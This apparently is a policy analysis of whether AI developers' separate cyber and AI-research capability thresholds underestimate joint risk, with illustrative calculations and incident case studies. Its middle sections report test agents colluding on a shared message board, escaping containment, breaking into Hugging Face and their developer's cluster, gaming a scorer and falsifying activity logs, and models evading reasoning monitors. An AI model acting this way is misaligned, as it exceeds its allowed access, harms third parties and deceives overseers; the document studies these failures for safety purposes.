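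Better pretraining is another possible common cause, but it cannot explain everything. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi uses OpenAI's perplexity figures and finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Capture-the-flag scores jumped during that period, so the jump probably came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity was from that generation. The timing suggests a link, but OpenAI was also changing its other training, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

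Coding skill does not always carry over to hacking. Meta tested its Code World Model for cyber skills because it thought a strong coding model might also be able to automate attacks. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model did about as well as other open models, or worse. Meta had not fine-tuned the model for attacks, as a determined attacker might, so the tests could have underestimated its cyber skills.

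### How far training can separate the two

OpenAI's specialised cyber models are the best evidence that a developer can raise cyber ability without raising AI research ability as much. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 per cent of the flaws in a test on web applications without seeing their source code, while the general model GPT-6 Astra found 32.0 per cent, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*. The gap was similar in an earlier generation, for which TestingCatalog gives ExploitGym scores of 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber and about 26 per cent for GPT-5.5.

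Refusals explain part of such gaps. On another new test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber solved 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra refused every one under the access it was given. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to be better at specialised tasks and to refuse less. But refusals do not explain the whole difference. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra attempted.

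Still, OpenAI built its specialised models on general ones, and progress in the general models seems to have mattered more. The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI on *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Astra also reached the Critical level for cyber capability before OpenAI trained a cyber version of it, though that training then widened the gap between its hacking and research skills.

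Models with the same cyber rating can also differ in AI research capability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated both Critical in cybersecurity, but only Astra reached High in self-improvement. thezvi notes that the two models score very close to each other on OpenAI's version of Epoch's capability index, so a single measure of general capability would hardly have distinguished them as the test of research skill did.

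AI research and cyber capability also improved at different rates relative to the previous Astra. thezvi describes a huge jump on a test of how much a model can shorten the training of a small language model, whereas Irregular found no improvement in hacking, although other cyber results did improve.

Full automation of research may well take longer than automation of hacking, because a research agent gets fewer attempts. A model can often try an exploit and find out within minutes whether it works, while training a large model to test an idea may take weeks and a great deal of computing power. A research agent also needs what researchers call taste, a sense of which questions are worth that time and computing power. None of the five self-improvement tests that thezvi lists requires a model to choose a research question. They cover the parts of research with a clear score, which are also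 the parts most like hacking. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level for self-improvement fairly soon after becoming a strong hacker and still be far from replacing scientists.

### How fast each ability is improving

Time horizons are one way to put the two capabilities on a common scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR developed the method, and others have applied it to hacking, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the research firm Lyptus Research, whose study used ten professional security experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's estimates, and The Decoder reports Lyptus's. For research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures on how often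 the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

| What was measured | Result | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks done with 80% reliability | Doubling every 8 months (November 2025 estimate), then every 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | AISI |
| Length of offensive cyber tasks done with 50% reliability | Doubling every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024 | Lyptus Research |
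| Research tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | Success up from 23% to 46%, March to October 2026 | OpenAI's own |
| Research tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | Success up from 13% to 35%, March to October 2026 | OpenAI's own |

OpenAI does not give a doubling time, but one can be estimated roughly from its figures. In October its agents succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 23 per cent of tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could manage at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is in the same range as the cyber estimates. The comparison is loose because AISI's estimates require 80 per cent reliability on fixed tests, while OpenAI's come from its own staff's work, and researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

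The two capabilities differ more in level than in rate of improvement. Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated company networks, has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not interrupted, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error had given the two Astra models access to more internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials, and nobody was defending the network. Even with those advantages, succeeding in every uninterrupted run is a much higher level of performance than failing at more than half of the research tasks that take a person a few hours.

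Research performance is also very uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The company still describes people as central to its research, but its researchers clearly value the agents. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth at least $23,000 worth. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. Such heavy use may not mean equally fast progress in the resulting models. Anthropic's estimates of its overall pace come closer to measuring that progress, but they depend on the same disputed baselines as its threshold.

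The cyber trend is also uncertain, because AISI could not tell whether the models that beat its February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 as part of a project to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

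Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview had improved as much at finding flaws. Anthropic's partners reported far more of them than before, but they were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from the company. In curl, a heavily audited code library that AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The date at which "cyber capability" arrived therefore depends partly on whether the term refers to finding flaws or exploiting them.

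Tests also become too easy quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations that were supposed to stay hard for years but reached their ceiling within months. OpenAI claims a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. Reaching the maximum can make the two abilities look more independent than they are, because the hacking score stops rising while the research score keeps rising. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's only visible improvement was in cost, because the older Astra had already succeeded every time. AISI estimated a median of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $429.

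Safeguards can hide a capability completely. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through 50 trials of multistage attacks at each level of customer access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. With ordinary access, safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. The model completed four trials with the access for defenders and 34 with the access meant for professional attack-testing teams. Comparing the ordinary version's hacking score with its research score would therefore have shown no connection between them.

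### The order so far

| Company | Cyber | AI research | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | February 2026 | November 2026 | About nine months |
| OpenAI, Critical level | September 2026 | Not announced | Unknown |
| Anthropic | April 2026: access to Mythos Preview restricted (no formal threshold) | November 2026: threshold declared met | About seven months |
| Google | September 2026: could not rule out that Argon was approaching the level | No end-to-end acceleration found | Unknown |

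OpenAI's record is the clearest because it rates the same models on both scales. It rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and none of them High in self-improvement. Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement eleven weeks later, on 17 November. The true gaps may be somewhat shorter. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at that level it has released externally, so an internal model could have reached that level earlier. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the research threshold, which would shorten Anthropic's gap from seven months to about three.

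These intervals depend heavily on where each company set its thresholds. For self-improvement, OpenAI set High at the level of a good assistant and Critical at full automation. Critical in cyber and High in self-improvement were reached eleven weeks apart, which could be used to argue that the capabilities arrive together. But Critical in self-improvement has not been reached, so comparing the two Critical levels would support the opposite conclusion.

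A simple calculation shows how much the lines matter. Suppose that a model's time horizon is the same for hacking and for research and that both double at the same rate, so the two abilities are perfectly correlated. If the research threshold requires a horizon *n* times as long as the cyber threshold does, the time between them is

doubling time × log₂ *n*.

With *n* = 8, research needs three more doublings. The gap would be 24 months at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, and about 14 months at its later estimate of 4.7. These figures are only illustrative, because no company has expressed its thresholds in hours. Still, even perfectly correlated abilities can cross their thresholds more than a year apart, and faster progress shortens the gap even if the thresholds stay the same.

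The first premise therefore depends on how long safeguards take to become secure. The events of 2026 favour it, at least for partial automation of research. In the nine months between OpenAI's two High ratings, its models broke into Hugging Face and got out of a training environment onto the internet, and the company twice paused training to tighten its controls. That work was unfinished when the second rating came. In the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reported that both models had at first become easier to jailbreak and that the new Astra was better than the old one at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

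The premise is much weaker for full automation of research. No company has announced that its models can replace its scientists, and if the need for research taste and slow experiments delays that step for years, companies may have time to secure their cyber safeguards first. But a model that could do all of a company's AI research would still almost certainly be a strong hacker, unless the company had found a way to train that skill out of it.

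## How cyber skill and automated research change each other's risk

The second premise of the argument against separate thresholds is that hacking ability and AI research ability together pose more risk than the sum of their separate risks. A break-in doesn't count towards this extra risk if the model would have managed it without any research ability.

Cyber skill and automated research could combine to cause harm in three ways. Automated research could produce better hacking models sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Hackers with AI help could steal a model that does AI research and use it to build stronger models. A model doing research inside a company could also hack into systems it isn't authorized to access. The two capabilities need not be in the same model, since a thief could use one company's model to steal another's.

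### Less warning of better hacking models

If AI does more of the work of building AI, new models should arrive sooner. Hacking and AI research rely on much the same coding ability, so most new models will be better at hacking, even if no one trained them for it. Developers then have less time to prepare their cyber safeguards.

Suppose a developer gets its alert when a model's time horizon for cyber tasks is *d* doublings short of the critical level. Then

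lead time = *d* × doubling time ÷ speed-up,

where the speed-up is how much faster progress becomes through automated research. At the AI Security Institute's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, an alert one doubling early gives 4.7 months of warning. Anthropic's doubled rate of progress would cut that to about ten weeks, and OpenAI's fivefold rate would cut it to about four. A safeguard that takes three months to build would be ready in time only at the original pace.

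But automated researchers might also build safeguards faster, so the danger grows only if they speed up hacking ability more than protection. That seems likely for safeguards that depend on outsiders, such as other companies installing a patch, and less likely for safeguards that are mostly software, such as monitors.

There is little direct evidence that automated research has shortened anyone's lead time yet. OpenAI first warned publicly that Astra might be Critical for cyber 25 days before the final rating, but nobody has shown that automated research shortened that gap. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that staff were using heavily in August to write software and automate engineering work. This sped up development, yet Anthropic considered the model a smaller leap than Mythos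 Preview had been in April. The bigger leap therefore came earlier, when AI was presumably doing less of the research.

A more basic objection is that OpenAI's best models have already reached its top cyber level, so faster research can't make them reach it any sooner. Faster research could still produce skills beyond that level, where OpenAI has no threshold. It could also shorten the warning time at companies whose models are further behind, as Google's seem to be.

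### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the evidence on the other two dangers comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the incident in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent account, mainly of 7 to 13 July, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

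OpenAI was running the hacking test ExploitGym. To measure its models' full ability, it had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the incident ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. (OpenAI calls the experimental model an "internal-only research model", but that does not mean its job was AI research.)

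Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

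OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents started with login details that users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrative control over some of the company's systems, and copied private data and four private code repositories. They went from a single server to high-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

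The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly looking for clues to how the automatic scorer worked. That conclusion fits the details better, because many agents had already worked out the correct answer but assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would reject it unless they had used the intended method. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out, the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

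Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One hesitated for that reason but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. A few refused to take part. Neither account describes agents with long-term aims of their own, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The incident is strong evidence of what cyber skill can do under weak containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. One team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

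OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. Both figures come from OpenAI, which had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, but the results suggest that precautions it already used elsewhere would have helped a great deal.

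The incident is much weaker evidence about automated research. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity but not for self-improvement. The experimental model did most of the damage, and hacking skill was enough to do it. The agents did organise something like a research programme, in which one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. But they were studying a test scorer, which is a much easier problem than designing a better AI model, and they never found a general way to fool it in the period that Wijk and colleagues examined.

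The clearest link to research is that OpenAI trained the experimental model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and an automated researcher needs both qualities. Agents that did more reasoning on a task were also more likely to join the message board. Training models for long research projects may therefore make their hacking skill more dangerous, even if it does not improve that skill.

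### Breaches during tests at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, the models had internet access even though their instructions said they had none. They therefore did not have to escape the test environment, and they got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

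The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but rejected it, partly because it took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

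Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed this in September after a newspaper report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. The model guessed one password and found other login details in public online records. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's position that it had no need to announce the break-ins because Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage. Outsiders would need the transcripts to check whether Gemini did stop. ETV Bharat contrasts Gemini with Claude, which it says did not stop on realising that the companies were real, but this is true only of Opus 4.7. Meta has disclosed a similar case, which it said involved neither an escape from a secure test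 nor an advanced attack.

None of these models was doing AI research, but a model that mistakes real systems for a simulation could make the same mistake while doing research inside its developer's own network.

### Stealing a model that can do research

Better hacking tools make it more likely that someone will steal a model's weights, and research ability makes the stolen weights more dangerous. These effects multiply. If *p* is the chance of theft and *L* is the harm that would follow, then

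expected harm from theft = *p* × *L*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 2 per cent and *L* is 100 units, so the expected harm is 2. If hacking tools triple the chance of theft, the expected harm rises to 6. If research ability instead makes a theft five times as harmful, it rises to 10. With both changes it becomes

0.06 × 500 = 30.

Adding the separate increases of 4 and 8 to the original 2 would give only 14. The other 16 units are the interaction.

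The full multiplication applies only if the same thieves benefit from both changes, and they may not. A leading state has the chips to use a stolen research model, but its hackers are already very good, so AI may add little to their chances of stealing one. A criminal gang would gain more from AI hacking tools but lacks the computing power to build a frontier model. The interaction is probably largest for attackers in between, such as a mid-sized state with plenty of chips and mediocre hackers.

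The July incident makes theft look more likely because it showed that agents can take over well-defended systems without human direction. OpenAI responded in part by tightening access to model weights. The stolen code repositories also matter, because much of the value of AI research lies in code and know-how. However, OpenAI did not report that the agents took any weights, and the agents started inside its network, which an outside thief would first have to enter.

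OpenAI could make model theft harder by limiting who may use its best hacking models, but perhaps only for a while, because it expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon. The incident provides no evidence on whether a thief could use a stolen model to build a stronger one.

### A research model inside its developer's systems

A model that does AI research needs access to code, data and computing power. Its developer can restrict access to each, but a model that is good at hacking may be able to get around the restrictions. It could then copy itself, interfere with the training of its successor or falsify the records that its overseers rely on.

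Part of this happened in July. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's technical report describes agents attacking OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster and had reached credentials for several cloud services. Agents running on a different experimental model gained some of this access by reusing material that earlier agents had left behind. A model can therefore benefit from a break-in it did not carry out, so it may not need to be an outstanding hacker itself.

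Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human reviewers. But the investigators could not rule out having missed more skilful forgeries.

SC Media reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that models will tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited the recent cyber incidents as a reason.

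One objection is that OpenAI had asked the July agents to hack, whereas a model assigned to debug training code would have less reason to attack anything. OpenAI had also left the July agents without the monitoring it applied to most of its internal coding agents. But similar behaviour had already appeared in ordinary training, on a task closer to everyday research work than ExploitGym is. In May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet could not reach the files it needed, so it tried, unsuccessfully, to break through to the internet.

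Automated research could make such behaviour more common. OpenAI found that its training sometimes rewarded models for getting around faulty tasks, and that the experimental model tried to probe its surroundings more often as training went on. The company tries to repair faulty tasks but struggles to catch them all at such a scale. If AI agents start producing training tasks faster than people can check them, more faults will probably get through.

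It is also possible that hacking skill adds little risk, because access can substitute for it. A model with permission to edit its successor's training code can sabotage the code without breaking into anything. Hacking skill therefore adds the most risk when a developer relies on narrow permissions, and adds less as those permissions widen. Companies will probably widen them as they automate more research, so the risk added by hacking skill could shrink even while the total risk grows.

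### Finding and fixing flaws

Hacking skill also reduces some of these risks, because a developer can use it to find flaws in its own systems before a thief or a misbehaving model does. OpenAI uses its models this way and is working towards doing so continuously. It also told JFrog about the flaws its agents had exploited in JFrog's software, and helped check the patches.

Even in its own network, a company does not always fix weaknesses before AI agents exploit them. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through other weaknesses.

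Fixing other people's software takes longer. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox that earlier AI testing had missed, but users aren't protected from a flaw until they install a fix. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* reports that Anthropic will give software makers less time before it publishes the flaws it finds. For reports sent from January 2027, the limit falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic reasons that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it secret no longer protects users for months.

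The shorter deadline may push companies to act faster, but it will also expose users whose suppliers can't keep up. Some of Anthropic's serious reports have already passed the 90-day deadline without disclosure. It tries to help by including a patch or workaround where it can, and by agreeing on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch of reports. Finding flaws now seems easier than fixing them, which favours attackers for the time being.

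### Automated safety research

AI can speed up safety work as well as the development of stronger models. In one small but well-documented example, Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The three investigators judged that, without AI, an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

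The agents' work was often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which could make malicious behaviour sound innocent. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

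OpenAI's cyber safeguards also interfered with the analysis until the company gave the investigators access to the model without them. People who study how models hack need a model they can use to analyze text about hacking, so stricter cyber limits on research models can slow safety work.

OpenAI had more success with a narrower task. After July, it used AI monitors to review earlier training and test runs, and found that complex forms of cheating had increased during the experimental model's training. Monitors are good at finding a kind of behaviour once people know what to look for. Judging whether a model is safe is harder to automate, because an error may go unnoticed, whereas a failed attempt to make a model more capable usually shows up in its test scores. Automated research may therefore speed up capability work more than safety work, even if a company puts equal effort into both.

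### Whether the combination adds risk

| Effect of combining the two | Probable direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research produces better hackers sooner | More risk, unless safeguards speed up equally | Weak: plausible reasoning but no measured case |
| Hacking makes theft of research models easier | More risk, mainly from attackers with many chips and few skilled hackers | Moderate for the chance of theft, none for what a thief could build |
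| Hacking extends a research model's access | More risk, especially where permissions are narrow | Strong for hacking from inside a company, indirect for models doing research |
| Hacking skill helps to repair systems | Less risk, mostly in a developer's own network | Good for finding flaws, weaker for fixing them in time |
| Automated research speeds up safety work | Less risk, if people can check the results | A few cases, with frequent errors |

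For now, cyber skill and automated research probably increase each other's risk, mainly because of what models could do inside their developers' networks. The combination is likely to be most dangerous soon after a model first acquires both abilities, because a new model can attack systems as soon as it is running, while patches and safety research take weeks or months to take effect.

Nobody can yet quantify how cyber skill and automated research change each other's risk, and the July incident can't be used to estimate this because it involved hacking without automated AI research. A developer could measure part of the effect by running models with different levels of hacking skill in a sealed copy of its own network. It would give the models research tasks and varying levels of access, then compare how much damage they could do with the normal safeguards on.

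## Whether separate triggers underestimate the joint risk

Separate triggers underestimate the risk of a model just below both thresholds, and they can leave a company too little time to respond when automated research speeds up progress. They work much better once a model has clearly crossed both thresholds, because the company must then apply both sets of safeguards. The premises about timing and interaction are reasonably well supported for partial automation of AI research. The third premise, that existing safeguards do not fully cover the added risk, is true of only some models.

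A company could underestimate the joint risk by failing to add the two risks together, overlooking how they interact, underestimating the chance of crossing both thresholds at once, or overestimating the time between crossings.

### A model just below both thresholds

The total risk from a model with both abilities is its cyber risk plus its AI research risk plus the interaction. In an invented example, a company will accept a total risk of 1, in whatever unit it likes. It sets each threshold at the level of capability that would bring a risk of 1 by itself. A model at 0.8 on each count reaches neither threshold and triggers nothing, but even with no interaction it carries

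0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

This error does not depend on any link between hacking and AI research. The same error would occur for a model at 0.8 for hacking and 0.8 for biological weapons, and more thresholds make it worse. OpenAI tracks three dangers, so on these assumptions a model just below High in all of them could carry almost three times the acceptable risk without needing any safeguards.

Now suppose that the two abilities also make each other more dangerous, for instance because the model can hack its way past the limits on its research work. If that adds another 0.6, still an invented figure, the total is

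0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2.

A company that added the two risks but ignored their interaction would still flag this model, because the sum of 1.6 is already over the limit. The interaction changes the decision only for models whose separate risks add up to less than 1. If it grows in proportion to each risk, it would be about 0.19 for a model at 0.45 on each count, which raises that model's total from 0.9 to 1.09. Much of the underestimate therefore comes from not adding the two risks together, which a company could correct without knowing how the two abilities interact.

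OpenAI accepts in principle that a capability can increase the risk from other capabilities even if it poses no direct risk itself. One reason it gives for making a capability a research category is that it may "not cause direct risks" but could undermine the safeguards against tracked dangers. However, OpenAI rates hacking and AI research mainly by the harm each could do on its own.

A company could avoid the adding-up error by starting from a limit on risk. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds because risk is hard to estimate. If the limit applied to all dangers combined, the company would have to set each threshold low enough to keep the total risk within the limit.

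Nuclear regulators have assessed total risk for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Analysts compare this with the combined frequency of all the accident sequences they have identified, so even a sequence that looks negligible on its own counts towards the total.

### Crossing both thresholds at once

How often a model crosses both thresholds depends on how closely the two crossings are related. Suppose, in another invented example, that a company's next model has a 20 per cent chance of crossing each threshold. If the crossings were independent, the chance of both would be

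0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 per cent.

With a correlation of 0.7 between the two events, it would be

0.04 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.152, or 15.2 per cent.

Correlation also makes it less likely that the model will cross only one threshold. The table shows how this affects expected harm if each crossing causes 1 unit of harm, first with no interaction and then with 10 extra units when the model crosses both thresholds.

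| | Independent | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing both | 4% | 15.2% |
| Chance of crossing exactly one | 32% | 9.6% |
| Expected harm without interaction | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm with 10 more for both | 0.8 | 1.92 |

Without interaction, the company suffers a double loss more often and a single loss less often, and the average stays the same. So evidence that hacking and research skill rise together does not by itself show that separate thresholds underestimate the expected harm. A critic also has to show that the combination does extra damage. (The company might still care about the correlation if it could cope with one disaster but not two.)

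The correlation of 0.7 is close to the median that Epoch AI found between benchmarks, but Epoch compared rankings of models, not threshold crossings. If 0.7 is instead the correlation between the two underlying abilities, and both follow a bell curve, the chance of crossing both thresholds is about 11 per cent. The expected harm is then about 1.5, still almost twice the figure for independent crossings.

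The correlation is more useful for planning. In the example, a company that sees its model cross one threshold should put the chance that the model has also crossed the other at 76 per cent, rather than 20. The research results can therefore give a cyber team good warning.

Nuclear engineers met a similar problem with backup equipment. Say that each of two emergency pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in 10,000. But a flood, a fire or a maintenance mistake can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A simple model that Karl Fleming proposed in 1975 treats a fixed fraction of each pump's failures, called beta, as shared. With beta at 0.1, the chance that both pumps fail is

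0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

about 11 times the estimate for independent failures. In the same year, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that should have backed each other up.

The analogy fits the safeguards better than the capabilities, because nothing has failed when a model becomes good at both hacking and research. A developer may count closed test environments, monitoring and weight security as three barriers, but a model that is good enough at hacking could get past all of them. Multiplying their failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that all three fail.

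Two safety claims in Anthropic's August risk report could fail for the same reason. Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists, as a limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, they could hide abilities in some tests and bad intentions in others. Engineers reduce such common-cause failures by using backups of different designs and keeping them apart. Similarly, a developer could avoid relying on a monitor built from the model it watches.

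### Less time than planned

Because automated research can shorten lead time, a company that uses separate thresholds can also misjudge its schedule. A hypothetical company expects 12 months between two levels of cyber capability and needs nine months to build the safeguards for the upper one. If the rate of progress doubles, the gap shrinks to six months and the safeguards are three months late. Both thresholds may be in the right place, but the safeguards are late because the company kept its old cyber schedule after AI research changed the pace.

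The safeguards in this example are on time as long as progress speeds up by a factor of less than 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.33. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had forecast a speed-up below that, of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. METR's study of Anthropic in November found a faster pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

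| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | The 12-month gap becomes | Nine-month safeguards are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Top of Greenblatt's forecast | 9.2 months | Just in time |
| 1.5 | Bottom of METR's interval | 8.0 months | 1 month late |
| 1.9 | METR's estimate | 6.3 months | 2.7 months late |
| 2.8 | Top of METR's interval | 4.3 months | 4.7 months late |

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but the safeguards are just as late if progress speeds up for some other reason. A more serious limitation is that the index measures general capability, and progress in hacking may not have sped up as much.

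A company may also notice the change too late. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included. Outsiders who need time to prepare, such as software makers who must patch their products, could not have seen it. According to UA.News, Anthropic told investors that using AI in its research could make model development outpace its ability to develop, test and introduce suitable safety measures.

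OpenAI went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in roughly seven months, which is close to the halved gap in the example. But OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February as a precaution, and if the model was still below High, the real gap was shorter. The seven-month figure also doesn't show that automated research shortened the gap, because nobody knows how long the step would have taken at the earlier pace.

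Nine months may be too pessimistic for some safeguards. In a reply to critics that thezvi reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. If similar safeguards took about four months in the example, they would be ready in time even if progress tripled. Anthropic also gave itself time by first limiting the models to selected partners. Holding back a release works well against misuse by customers, but it does less about a model that employees already use for research, and it does not speed up work on weight security.

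### What both sets of safeguards leave out

Supporters of separate thresholds can answer much of this by pointing out that a model over both thresholds gets both sets of safeguards. This is a good reply if those safeguards also work against the combined risk from the two capabilities.

Take an invented model at 1.2 on each count. If the interaction grows in proportion to both risks, as before, it comes to 1.35. Suppose that each set of safeguards removes 90 per cent of the risk it was designed for, leaving 0.12 of each. If the safeguards do nothing about the interaction, the remaining risk is

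0.12 + 0.12 + 1.35 = 1.59,

which is over the limit of 1. If they also remove 90 per cent of the interaction, it is only

0.12 + 0.12 + 0.135 = 0.375.

Weight security helps prevent the theft of both hacking models and research models, so it also reduces the extra danger of someone stealing a model that can do both. Google similarly says in a footnote that security measures are generally beneficial against both misuse and research risks, but that its safeguards on use differ between the two because the harm comes from different kinds of deployment.

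Safeguards on use, such as identity checks and refusals for customers, can miss the combined risk because they don't stop a research model from breaking into its own developer's systems. Monitoring and closed environments help against this, and OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards at its High level in cybersecurity. At Google, these safeguards would come with the research levels, so a model above the cyber level and just below a research level could work inside the company without them, unless it had also reached the stealth level.

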